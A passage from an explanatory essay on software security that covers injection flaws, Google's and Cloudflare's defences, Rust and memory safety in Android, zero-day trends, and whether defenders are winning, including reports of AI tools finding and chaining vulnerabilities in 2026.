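The alert followed an attack that affected thousands of organisations through a file-transfer product. CISA's notice doesn't name the product, but the description fits MOVEit, which an extortion group attacked in 2023. CISA and the FBI urged senior executives at software companies to order a formal review of their code and, if the review found injection flaws, to have developers eliminate that whole class of flaw from current and future products.

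The research organisation MITRE ranks the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses each year by how common and how severe they are. SQL injection rose from sixth in 2021 to third in the *2022 CWE Top 25* (2022). It stayed third in 2023 and 2024, then rose to second, behind cross-site scripting, in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

The rise to second place doesn't necessarily mean developers are making the mistake more often. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more SQL injection records than the year before, but the counts for most weaknesses rose. People disclosed more vulnerabilities, and the organisations publishing them identified the type of mistake in 67% of cases, up from 53%.

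MITRE also stopped merging narrow categories into broader ones. Out-of-bounds writes fell from second in 2024 to fifth in 2025, when MITRE listed stack and heap buffer overflows separately. SQL injection may have moved up partly because MITRE split a category that had ranked above it.

Even with these problems, a class of bugs that stays near the top of the list for years hasn't been eliminated. MITRE's ranking can still be consistent with Google's results, because it doesn't account for how many people use each piece of software. A flaw in a hobbyist's website plug-in can count as much as an equally severe flaw in a product used by thousands of companies. If one company removes SQL injection from its applications, the total across all software may barely change.

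The most common flaws aren't always the ones attackers use most. For each type of flaw, the 2025 list gives the number of vulnerabilities that also appear in a catalogue of known exploited flaws. SQL injection had four, compared with 14 for use-after-free and 20 for *OS command injection*, in which an outsider's text becomes part of an instruction to the operating system. But these counts can understate the harm, since one flaw in a file-transfer product affected thousands of organisations.

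Like SQL injection, OS command injection arises when a program builds a command by joining strings. It was ninth on MITRE's 2025 list, and two other forms of injection were tenth and twenty-third. A safe interface for databases doesn't protect code that sends commands to the operating system. Developers have to build a separate safe interface for each language in which their programs issue commands.

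### Why more companies haven't copied Google

Google had advantages that many organisations lack. Wang and colleagues note that the rule is easier to enforce there because the company keeps its code in one shared repository, builds all of it with the same tools and requires a review of every change. It can also require particular people to approve changes to particular files. A small team of experts can therefore set a rule once and apply it to tens of thousands of engineers. A company with fifty separate projects and five ways of building them would have to repeat much of the work.

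Google has released versions of its JavaScript checks and safe libraries for anyone to use, so smaller developers don't have to build their own. Wang and colleagues say any individual project can adopt them. But someone still has to decide to do so, and then deal with the old code that fails the checks.

The internet company Cloudflare chose a method that is easier to add to existing code. In *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes*, Pulla, Trishna and Lilly describe a scanner that checks every proposed change for signs of injection. The security team first ran the scanner's rules without blocking any changes, to find and reduce false alarms. It then made the rules compulsory, so a change that breaks one can't go into production until someone fixes it.

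Cloudflare says new rules introduced in the second half of 2024 led to a further 44% reduction in potential SQL and code injection vulnerabilities. It doesn't give the numbers behind the percentage, or say how many of the potential vulnerabilities an attacker could have exploited. Its scanner is also less thorough than Google's compiler, which rejects a query unless it can confirm that the text came from a trusted source. The scanner only stops code when it recognises a problem, so it can miss mistakes that its rules don't describe.

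Organisations that buy their software can't use either method on it. The thousands of organisations affected by the file-transfer attack hadn't written the vulnerable query and couldn't control how the manufacturer built its product. The manufacturer could have enforced the rule, but CISA and the FBI could only urge it to do so.

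## Memory-safe languages

Google's database interface relies on the compiler to reject one kind of dangerous code. In a *memory-safe language*, the compiler or runtime (the software that supports a program while it runs) similarly rules out most memory-safety bugs throughout a program. The best-documented test is Android, Google's phone operating system. Its developers used to write most of the low-level parts in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory themselves. Around 2019, they began to prioritize safer languages for new code.

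Some memory-safe languages are decades old. Java, Python and C# prevent use-after-free with a *garbage collector*, which releases a piece of memory only when the program can no longer reach it. The collector sometimes pauses the program. Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that such delays are unacceptable in a phone's modem, which has to respond in real time. Rust, a newer language, avoids them by checking how a program uses memory before the program runs.

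### How Rust stops a use-after-free and an overflow

In Rust, every piece of data has one *owner*, the variable responsible for it. Code can hand the data to a new owner, but then the old name stops working. These three lines break that rule:

```
let name = String::from("Margaret");
drop(name);
println!("{}", name);
```

The first line stores a name, the second passes it to `drop`, which releases the memory, and the third would print it. Rust's compiler rejects this program. A C compiler will generally build the equivalent, which then prints whatever happens to be in that memory.

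Code can also *borrow* data, which means using it through a reference without becoming its owner. Many references can read the same data at once, but nothing can change the data while any of them is in use. No reference can outlast the data it points to.

```
let mut names = vec![String::from("Margaret")];
let first = &names[0];
names.clear();
println!("{}", first);
```

Here `first` refers to the first name in a list. The third line empties the list, so the fourth would read memory the program had already released. The *borrow checker*, the part of the compiler that enforces these rules, rejects the third line because `first` is still in use. In a real program, different people might have written those lines years apart in different files, so a reviewer could easily miss the connection.

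An overflow is harder to catch in advance, because the compiler usually can't know how much data a user will send. Rust therefore checks each position as the program runs. A Rust version of the earlier user-name program might copy the input like this:

```
let mut name = [0u8; 16];
for i in 0..input.len() {
    name[i] = input[i];
}
```

The space for the name has positions 0 to 15. If an attacker sends 32 bytes, the program stops when the loop reaches position 16, before writing there, so the return address is safe. An attacker can still use the missing length check to crash the program, perhaps repeatedly, but not to take control of it.

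### What "unsafe" code permits

An operating system has to communicate with hardware and with older code in C, and Rust's compiler can't check either, so Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`. Code inside the block can use raw memory addresses and call functions that the compiler can't confirm are safe, but most of Rust's usual checks still apply. Other memory-safe languages have similar exceptions, and Carlini and colleagues give examples from Java and Python.

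Unsafe blocks are labeled, so reviewers know where to look. In 2022, Android's new software for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio, contained two of them. According to Google (2022), the extra attention they received helped engineers find a possible bug that depended on the timing of two operations. Google's security experts review exceptions to its rules for web code in a similar way. But a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so the guarantee for the whole program depends on people getting these blocks right.

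### Android from 2019 to 2025

Android's developers mostly left their old C and C++ code in place and kept fixing bugs in it, while writing more of the new code in Java, Kotlin and Rust. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most of the new code was in memory-safe languages.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities (calculated) |
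|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | no count given | below 20% | – |

The counts come from Android's security bulletins and include serious vulnerabilities found by Google and by outsiders who reported them through its bounty programme. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) projects the 2024 total from the 27 vulnerabilities in that year's bulletins up to September. Google also acknowledged a slight rise in 2023, when it received unusually many reports. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives the 2025 share as it stood with about two months of the year left.

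The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen 62% by 2022 and was projected to be down 84% by 2024. The drop in their share of all vulnerabilities exaggerates the improvement up to 2022, because other vulnerabilities roughly doubled in those years. If those others had stayed at about 70, the share would have fallen only to about 55%.

The increase in other vulnerabilities also suggests that people were still looking for them. Android's bulletins contained around 20 vulnerabilities a month from 2019 to 2022, so a general loss of interest doesn't explain the fall in memory-safety reports. This argument is weaker for 2024, when the figures imply only about 150 vulnerabilities for the year, or 12 to 13 a month.

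Memory-safety bugs also did the most damage. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. Over the previous few years, they made up 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited.

### Why the old code could stay

Vulnerabilities in Android fell quickly even though most of its code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that old code gets safer as people find and fix its bugs, so most of the danger comes from new or recently changed code.

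The main independent evidence is *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which studied more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in the C and C++ code of 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium. It used each project's change history to estimate when a vulnerability had entered the code, and tested the method on 1,171 whose origins were already known. The average vulnerability lasted 1,501 days, or about four years, before being fixed. The average was about two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL.

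The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the same fraction of the remaining vulnerabilities disappeared each year. An average lifetime of 1,501 days implies that about 22% disappear each year, which happens to match the rate on Rescorla's 2004 curve. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between memory bugs and other kinds in the three projects with the most data.

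An invented example shows how this helps a team that changes only its new code. Suppose a system contains 1,000 undiscovered memory-safety bugs. Each year, people fix 20% of the bugs present at the start of the year and developers add 200 new ones, so the total stays at 1,000. If developers switch most new code to a memory-safe language and add only 20 bugs a year, the total falls to 820 after one year, then to 676, 561, 469 and 395 over the next four. Nobody has to rewrite old code or search harder for bugs. The table compares this with the team's other options.

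| Change | Bugs after one year | Bugs after five years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Add 20 new bugs a year instead of 200 | 820 | 395 | 100 |
| Fix 40% a year instead of 20% | 800 | 539 | 500 |
| Remove 500 bugs at the start, then continue as before | 600 | 836 | 1,000 |
| Add 20 a year and fix 40% | 620 | 124 | 50 |

Doubling the rate of fixes works slightly better than safer code in the first year, but the total never falls below 500 because developers keep adding 200 bugs a year. The benefit of a single cleanup gradually disappears, so a surge of fixes like Firefox's in April 2026 has a lasting effect only if the faster fixing continues or developers add fewer new bugs.

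Google ran a more realistic simulation in which the code doubled every six years and developers took ten years to move new work to safe languages. In it, vulnerabilities fell sharply even while the amount of unsafe code grew. Google also calculated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Rewriting a line of old code would therefore reduce risk less, on average, than writing a new line in a safe language.

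Old code may not get safer as quickly as these figures suggest. Like Ozment and Schechter's estimate for OpenBSD, the average includes only bugs that somebody has found. Fast growth also lowers the average, because when most of a program's code is young, most of its bugs are too. If the number of new bugs doubled every six years, as the code does in Google's simulation, an observed average of 1,501 days would mean that only about 12% of existing bugs disappear each year. In the example, if the total starts out steady at 1,000 bugs and developers again cut new bugs by nine-tenths, about 575 would remain after five years instead of 395.

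The change of language probably doesn't explain all of Android's improvement either. Google's simulation assumes that vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average. At that rate, even if developers had added no new memory-safety bugs after 2019, about 30% of the old ones would have remained in 2022. Reports of memory-safety bugs in 2022 were at 38% of their 2019 level. If reports are proportional to the number of bugs, safe languages could have caused the whole drop only by preventing nearly 90% of new memory-safety bugs from 2019 onwards. But memory-safe code didn't make up even half of Android's new code until 2022.

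Android's engineers were also improving their C and C++ in those years, with more fuzzing and better tools for detecting memory errors. Google accepts that this may have contributed but points out that other projects adopted the same tools without a similar change in their mix of vulnerabilities. General improvements in programming are a less likely explanation. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities over time, and Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about OpenBSD and Firefox.

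### One potential flaw in five million lines

Comparing Rust with C and C++ is a more direct test. By November 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust. Developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release. Vander Stoep puts the historical figure for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines, and describes the reduction as more than a thousandfold. Taken literally, the two figures differ by a factor of 5,000.

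Only a small part of the gap can be due to the Rust code being much younger, which has given people less time to find its bugs. At the density of C and C++, 5 million lines would contain about 5,000 vulnerabilities. Even if all the Rust were only a year old and people found just 12% of its vulnerabilities each year, they would have found about 600 by now.

The comparison may also use an unusually bad sample of C and C++. When Google gave a similar density in 2022, it described "many" components, such as media, Bluetooth and NFC (the radio used for contactless payments), which handle data from outsiders and attract a lot of bug hunters. If more typical code had a tenth as many vulnerabilities, Rust's density would still be 500 times lower. The Rust figure is also uncertain because it is based on a single flaw. With worse luck, the same code could easily have had five or six, but that would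 still be only about one per million lines.

Correcting for how closely people looked is harder. Researchers may have neglected the Rust code because they expected to find little there, though it includes attractive targets such as the system that stores cryptographic keys. Only an extreme lack of scrutiny could explain a gap of several hundredfold, but a milder one could still make the true ratio quite different from the reported one. All the figures also come from Google, which has invested heavily in Rust. In a fairer test, outsiders would run one of the AI bug-finders of 2026 on Rust and C++ components that do similar jobs.

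Even unsafe Rust appears to have fewer vulnerabilities per line than C++. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the rate of Google's historical C and C++ code, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that they have fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks, developers keep the blocks small, and reviewers examine them more carefully.

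### Faster reviews and fewer reversals

Security measures often slow developers down, but Rust seems to have saved Android's developers time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers also had to *roll back* (withdraw after a problem) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes.

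He compared only changes that Google's own Android developers had made, and many of them worked in both languages. This makes it less likely that Rust simply attracted better programmers. But nobody assigned the work at random, and developers may have chosen Rust for new components, where a change is less likely to break something than in old C++. The figures also leave out the cost of training people and of connecting Rust to existing code.

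Safe languages can also make other defences unnecessary. Chromium's developers wrote their QR code generator in Rust and removed the sandbox around it, which made it run 20 times faster. Android's engineers saved several megabytes of memory by running the ultra-wideband software inside an existing process instead of isolating it. So a company that has little reason to spend money on security may still adopt Rust to save time or memory.

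### When unsafe code goes wrong

The one potential vulnerability in Android's Rust code was in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for a common image format. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust, rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, and could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google gave it the number CVE-2025-48530 to make sure the fix got priority.

An attacker couldn't have exploited the bug on a phone with Scudo, Android's default hardened memory allocator. An allocator assigns memory to programs. Scudo surrounds large blocks with *guard pages*, memory that the program isn't allowed to access, so an overflow into one crashes the program. The crash also helped engineers notice the bug, although they lost time because the crash report didn't clearly identify an overflow.

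Google doesn't yet require phone makers to use Scudo, so some phones wouldn't have had this protection. In 2024 the company predicted that it would rely less on mitigations as more of its code became memory-safe. The CrabbyAVIF bug is a reason to be careful about relying less on them, since a mitigation provided the protection that the code had lost by using unsafe Rust.

Carlini and colleagues describe a similar bug that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 in a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that lets one physical computer run several virtual ones. Cloud companies use these programs to keep customers apart, even when some are attackers. This monitor used a memory-safe language but contained unsafe operations because it had to communicate directly with hardware. A mistake in one of these operations let a malicious virtual machine write to the monitor's memory on the host computer.

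An attacker could easily have used this bug to crash the host. Mythos Preview couldn't turn it into a working exploit, though Carlini and colleagues think it might have been useful as part of an exploit chain. They didn't name the program in April because its developers hadn't fixed the bug. One example doesn't show how common such bugs are, but it confirms that AI models can find them in code where developers expect very few.

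### The C and C++ that remains

In November 2026, Google released fixes for 216 Android vulnerabilities. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), the most severe was a heap overflow in C++ code that makes preview images for photos and videos. An attacker might be able to use it to run code on a phone without the owner tapping anything. The file containing the bug has a copyright notice from 2017, but it isn't clear when the bug first appeared. About 44% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes.

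The size of the November update doesn't show that Android's long decline in memory-safety bugs has reversed. Cybernews doesn't report how many of the 216 flaws were of this kind, and monthly totals vary widely. Arghire (2026), in *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, reported about a ninth as many the month before. But the preview-image bug shows that old code can still contain some of the worst flaws.

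AI bug-finders could weaken the case for leaving such code alone. The measured lifetimes mostly reflect what people and fuzzers could find before 2022. If attackers can now find bugs that earlier searches missed for a decade, old code is a better target than its past record suggests. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix its bugs faster, as in the last row of the table, but the fixes protect only devices whose owners can install them.

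Much of the software on a phone comes from chip makers. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) lists about 50 flaws in components from hardware suppliers. Attackers were already exploiting one of these, a memory-corruption bug in Qualcomm's display software. The bug affected more than 200 kinds of chip, according to Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack* (2026). Google's record from 2019 to 2025 covers the Android platform, so the improvement it shows doesn't necessarily extend to suppliers' private code.

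A phone's modem is particularly hard to move to a memory-safe language. It runs tens of megabytes of code, mostly in C and C++, and attackers can reach it over the phone network. Project Zero has catalogued more than two dozen vulnerabilities in the Exynos modems that Google's Pixel phones use, 18 of them severe. Jacobs considers a full rewrite unrealistic in the near term, because suppliers built the code up over decades and treat much of it as a trade secret.

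For the Pixel 10, Google instead replaced one exposed part of the modem's software with a Rust version, as *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* explains. This part interprets replies from DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. The replies come from outside the phone and have a complicated format, so mistakes in handling them are both likely and dangerous. The Rust version added about 371 kilobytes to the modem's firmware. In Help Net Security's *Google makes it harder to exploit Pixel 10 modem firmware*, Google engineer Jiacheng Lu acknowledges that other critical memory-safety vulnerabilities may remain in the modem. Chromium's developers have similarly replaced the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format.

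Rust is also entering the Linux kernel, which is written mostly in C and which Mythos Preview repeatedly exploited from an ordinary user account. Linux added support for Rust in version 6.1, released in 2022. Google first enabled Rust in Android's version of Linux 6.12, which also included the company's first production driver written in Rust. Google is now working with Arm and the software company Collabora on a Rust driver for graphics chips. Drivers are a practical place to start because developers can write a new one in Rust without rewriting the rest of the kernel.

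Automatic translation might make the remaining code easier to replace. A tool can convert C to Rust almost line by line, but C programs pass memory addresses around without recording which part of the program owns the memory. A literal translation therefore has to rely heavily on unsafe blocks and can preserve the original bugs. To produce safe Rust, the tool has to work out which part of the program should own each piece of data, and sometimes reorganise the program to give the data a clear owner. A language model may be able to do this, but somebody still has to check that the new program behaves like the old one, including in rare cases that the tests don't cover.

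### Mistakes that have nothing to do with memory

Even a complete translation would leave *logic errors*, in which a program uses memory correctly but does the wrong thing. For example, a photo app might check that a user has logged in but not that the album belongs to that user. Rust would not catch this error, because its safety rules don't cover who should be able to see the album.

Google says most vulnerabilities in Android's Java code are logic errors, which are generally less severe than memory-safety bugs. A flaw that bypasses one permission usually exposes one type of information, and the attacker normally needs to have an app on the phone already. A memory-safety bug can give an attacker access to everything the affected program can reach, including ways to attack other programs.

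Rust would make some of the bugs from earlier cases less serious without eliminating them. The FFmpeg decoder could still confuse slice number 65,535 with an empty position if it were written in safe Rust, but it would stop before writing outside the frame's memory. Rust would not make the vulnerable login form any safer, because joining two strings is a safe use of memory even when one is a database query and the other is an attacker's text. Developers would still need a typed interface to prevent injection.

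## What the lasting gains share, and where attackers went instead

Each of the five defences leaves some attacks possible. The table compares what each defence covers, who had to do the work and how it fared against the AI tools of 2026.

| Defence | What changed | Covers a whole bug class? | Who had to act | What attackers can still do | Against AI tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Developers fix each bug that somebody finds | No | Developers for every bug, then every user | Find another bug, or attack machines without the fix | Models found hundreds of old bugs in Firefox |
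| Exploit mitigations | Systems and chips make bugs harder to exploit | No, the bugs remain | Makers of systems, chips and compilers, and sometimes each developer | Combine more bugs, or change data instead of code | Mythos Preview failed to attack Linux remotely but succeeded from a local account |
| Browser sandboxing | A hijacked renderer can reach very little | Contains bugs of many classes without removing them | A few browser makers | Escape with another bug, or steal what the renderer holds | XBOW's agents escaped Chrome's sandbox, but Firefox's frozen prototypes held |
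| Parameterized queries | The database never reads outside data as commands | Yes, for one command language | Every application developer, unless the interface forces them | Attack code that still joins strings, or another command language | Little public evidence |
| Memory-safe languages | The compiler or runtime blocks improper memory access | Yes, outside unsafe code | Developers writing new components | Attack unsafe code, old C and C++, or logic errors | Mythos Preview found a bug in unsafe operations but couldn't turn it into a working exploit |

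The bottom two rows look best partly because few people have published AI tests of them. Most of the 2026 results concern programs in C and C++. Sandboxes have had a harder test. XBOW's chain escaped one, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview also escaped, combining four vulnerabilities to get out of both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Google checked XBOW's report, whereas the Mythos Preview account is Anthropic's own.

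### What the successful defences had in common

The clearest lasting gains came from Google's typed interfaces and Android's move to safer languages. In both cases, engineers could define the failure before they knew of any particular attack. Using memory after releasing it is a bug in any program, so one compiler can check every program for it.

Logic errors have no such general definition. Before a machine can check who can see which photo album, somebody has to specify who should, and each new app needs its own specification. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of zero-days exploited in 2025, reports that attackers often used design flaws in business appliances. Vendors struggle to detect these flaws because the software is "behaving as designed".

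A machine also enforced the rule. Parameterized queries show how much this matters, because the technique is the same whether or not anything forces developers to use it. At Google the compiler forced them to, and hundreds of applications went more than a decade without a reported SQL injection flaw. Elsewhere developers mostly had to remember to use it. Charrier and colleagues found that SQL and command injection were still common in web-facing business appliances in 2025, and let attackers in without a difficult memory exploit. Google's staff and budget may explain some of the difference, but they don't explain why the cross-site scripting flaws that remained at Google were increasingly in code exempt from its rules.

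Protection also has to be on by default, as a case from Samsung phones illustrates. Between July 2024 and February 2025, several suspicious images appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. The images exploited Quram, a library that Samsung phones use to read pictures. A Samsung service periodically scans the images on the phone, including any WhatsApp has downloaded, so the victim only had to tap a stranger's picture to download it. A single bug that made Quram write outside its allotted memory then let the attacker run code inside the service and reach every photo and video on the phone.

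Other software has had defences against this kind of attack for years, but Quram had no pointer authentication or similar check on jumps, and it ran without a sandbox of its own. Charrier and colleagues saw no significant obstacle to the attack apart from address randomization, which the attackers got around.

The successful defences also didn't depend on anyone foreseeing the attacker's method. Mozilla's engineers froze Firefox's prototypes without knowing which component an attacker would go through. The security training organisation SANS describes a contrasting case from early 2026 in FreeScout, a free help-desk program. Its developers had patched an earlier flaw by checking for uploaded files whose names begin with a dot, which can have a special meaning to a web server. An attacker could get past the check by putting an invisible character before the dot, because the program removed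 that character only after checking the name. It then saved the file under the name it was supposed to reject.

The new flaw received the highest possible severity score because an attacker could take over the server just by emailing files to a FreeScout inbox. Researchers told owners to install the new patch and to turn off a setting that lets files in a folder change how the web server behaves. Turning off the setting helps no matter how the attacker disguises the file's name.

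Finally, a few owners could update everyone's software. Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023, and in March 2026 Google announced that full releases would come every two weeks instead of every four. Nobody has that control over business software in general. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers the telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report, which found that 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, which Verizon blames on the growing number of vulnerabilities.

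This last feature affects how many people a defence reaches more than how well it works. A Rust component is just as safe on a phone that no longer gets updates, but that phone will never receive the next Rust component.

A defence can have nearly all these features and still fail. The processor enforces Apple's memory tagging, which is always on, works against undiscovered bugs, and comes from one company that controls the whole system. Calif still reported bypassing it on a Mac in about a week. Like other mitigations, tagging leaves the bug in the program, so Calif needed only a method that the tags didn't cover. A parameterized query, by contrast, leaves no bug to exploit. The most durable gains came from rules that applied to the mistake itself, regardless of how an attacker might use it.

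Five cases are too few to show that all these features are necessary, and it is easy to find common features in successes after the fact. The evidence for machine enforcement is the strongest, because it comes from comparing the same technique with and without it. In the Samsung and FreeScout cases, several things were missing at once.

### Do redesigns count as iteration?

Someone who believes that security never converged could cite all of this as evidence, since the lasting gains came from replacing a design, while years of patching produced only slow improvements in programs such as OpenBSD. Google's history of memory safety fits this view. Google (2024) calls reactive patching the first generation of defences and says that every generation helped, but that the industry had "yet to achieve a truly scalable and sustainable solution". Memory-safety bugs stayed on a "stubbornly high plateau"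 until developers switched languages for new code. If redesign is what works, the lesson for AI might be to find the right design before building anything dangerous.

This is the strongest objection to using these cases as evidence for iteration, and it is partly right. Fixing one bug after another did not make software secure, but the redesigns relied heavily on lessons from earlier failures.

Engineers learned from failures which class of bug was worth a redesign. Prototype pollution was one of many possible problems in Firefox's privileged process until several researchers used it to escape the sandbox. Chromium's designers could estimate the value of their sandbox by studying the many vulnerabilities that other browsers had already patched. Android's developers knew that most of the system's vulnerabilities were memory-safety bugs. An engineer with only a list of imaginable attacks, like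 elspood's abuser stories, would have had much less reason to choose one class over another.

Attacks also led to improvements in the designs after they were deployed. Site isolation reached Chrome's desktop users a decade after the sandbox did, and Spectre had made that work urgent. More recent attacks suggest that such improvements have helped. Charrier and colleagues examined the browser sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 and found that all of them went through particular parts of the operating system or hardware. None relied on a general flaw in the sandbox itself, as some had in earlier years.

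One such attack on Android started with a bug in Chrome's renderer. The attackers then used a particular sequence of 3D graphics commands to trigger a use-after-free in Qualcomm's graphics library and took control of Chrome's separate graphics process. A third bug, in a Qualcomm driver, gave them deeper access to the phone. When attackers used a similar flaw in the library for another make of graphics chip, Google changed its own code to reject the dangerous sequence of commands. That change was a patch for one attack, and a lasting solution would have to include the chip makers' code.

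Iteration also helped good designs spread, which can take much longer than inventing them. *Secure by Design* (2024), a paper from Google's security engineers, traces the first report of memory-safety vulnerabilities to 1972. Languages that prevent most of them are even older. Lisp had a garbage collector by about 1960, and Java brought the approach to much business software in the 1990s. Operating systems stayed in C and C++ because their developers needed close control over the hardware. Even in Android, Java and Kotlin complement the low-level languages rather than replace them, according to Vander Stoep.

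Rust offered a similar level of control, but its first stable version came out only in 2015. Android's developers then adopted it gradually and measured the results. Rust code took less time to review than C++ code, and the gap grew between 2023 and 2024. Vander Stoep suggests it grew because the team had more experience with Rust. In the first nine months of 2025, Google's Android developers added slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting the code they removed.

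The redesign relied on ordinary patching as well, since Android's old C and C++ became safer only because people kept fixing it.

So redesign and iteration worked together in these cases. Still, a known solution took half a century to reach operating systems, and the process worked only because engineers survived the failures and could study them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to study it.

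### Ninety zero-days in 2025

Better security in a few products doesn't necessarily make people safer overall, because attackers can choose other targets. Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years.

The targets have changed more than the total number. Business software and appliances accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, a record, up from 36 the year before. About half of those 43 were in security and networking products, many of them devices that companies buy to keep attackers out. Operating systems, including those on phones, accounted for 39, up from 31. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, or at most eight, a marked decrease from 2021 and 2022.

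The total number of zero-days is a poor measure of security because stronger defences can raise it. If defences improve so that taking over a phone requires three zero-days instead of one, a single attack can add three to the total. Zero-days in phone operating systems rose from 9 to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute the rise partly to attacks that chained three or more bugs and partly to researchers recovering more complete chains than before. Attackers had also found new ways past recent defences, so better security doesn't explain all of the rise.

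The kinds of bug are also hard to compare over time. Memory corruption accounted for roughly 35% of the zero-days in 2025. Google had earlier estimated that 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day exploits were memory-safety bugs, according to ITPro's *Inside Google’s “promising and pragmatic” approach to fixing software development’s memory safety*. The figures come from different data, so they don't show that the share has halved.

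### Why so few were in browsers

Charrier and colleagues think the low browser figure is a sign that hardening is working. The sandbox escapes of 2025 support this view, since attackers went through graphics libraries and operating system components instead of the sandbox's general mechanisms. But the improvement may not have lasted. By November 2026, attackers had exploited at least eight zero-days in Chrome alone, which is about the maximum consistent with Google's review for all browsers in 2025. Some bugs may be classified differently in the two counts, and AI tools may have made browser bugs easier to find.

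Another possibility is that attackers moved to easier targets. The Samsung attack needed no browser bug because a photo could reach vulnerable code directly. Attackers also shifted sharply towards *edge devices*, such as routers and firewalls, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, citing Verizon's 2025 report, says that edge devices and virtual private networks (VPNs) made up 22% of the targets in attacks that exploited vulnerabilities, up from 3% a year earlier.

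But a fall in one place and a rise in another don't prove that the same attackers moved. According to SANS, Google attributed 15 of the 2025 zero-days to commercial spyware companies and 12 to state espionage groups. The spyware companies still wanted ways into phones and browsers, while the espionage groups focused on edge devices and security appliances, which accounted for just over half of the zero-days attributed to them. Those devices are attractive whatever happens to browsers, because an attacker who controls one is already inside the organisation's network. Displacement probably explains part of the change, but some of these attackers may never have been very interested in browsers.

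Phishing offers better evidence of displacement. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. As automated defences improved, email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions. Phishing by telephone rose to 11%, and some callers persuaded help-desk staff to let them past extra login checks. The attackers sought much the same access through a method that an email filter can't block.

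The third explanation is that attackers have become better at hiding. Charrier and colleagues believe this has reduced the number of browser attacks they see, but they can't say by how much. Better hiding seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because researchers were recovering more complete phone exploit chains in the same year. If browser attacks had remained common, some of those chains should have revealed them.

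Attacks are even harder to detect on edge devices, because most of them can't run the monitoring software that companies use on laptops and servers. Google counted 14 zero-days in these devices and thinks the true number is probably higher. Kutscher describes intruders who used malware called BRICKSTORM to stay on such devices for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discovered the intruders, they couldn't tell how the attack had begun. If concealment distorts Google's figures, the shift towards appliances may be larger than they show.

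The browser figure is therefore reasonable evidence that hardening worked up to 2025, but weak evidence that users as a whole became safer. One SANS editor drew the gloomier conclusion from the review that the industry doesn't seem to have "moved the needle much" on making products secure by default.

### Whether defenders are winning

In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025), Jason Healey and Tarang Jain tried to answer this for cyberspace as a whole. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, has twice worked on cybersecurity at the White House. The paper defines winning as shifting advantages away from attackers and making the shift last, which is close to the idea of a durable gain. It groups the evidence by what attackers have to do, how vulnerable software is, and how much harm results.

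Software appeared to be improving. Veracode, a company that scans applications for flaws, found that 52% of the applications it scanned in 2025 had none of the flaws on a standard list of the ten most critical risks to web applications, up from 32% in 2020 and 23% in 2010. Companies that pay for scanning probably care more about security than most, but that was also true in 2010.

The evidence on attackers was encouraging too. In Mandiant's data, the typical time intruders spent in a network before discovery fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. Attackers also seemed to rely less on stolen passwords and more on actual hacking, which Healey and Jain count as progress because hacking normally takes more effort.

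Verizon's next report showed a much larger shift in that direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20%, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Exploitation came first for the first time in the report's 19-year history, although it had led Mandiant's data for six years. The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so the AI bug-finders of 2026 did not contribute to the change.

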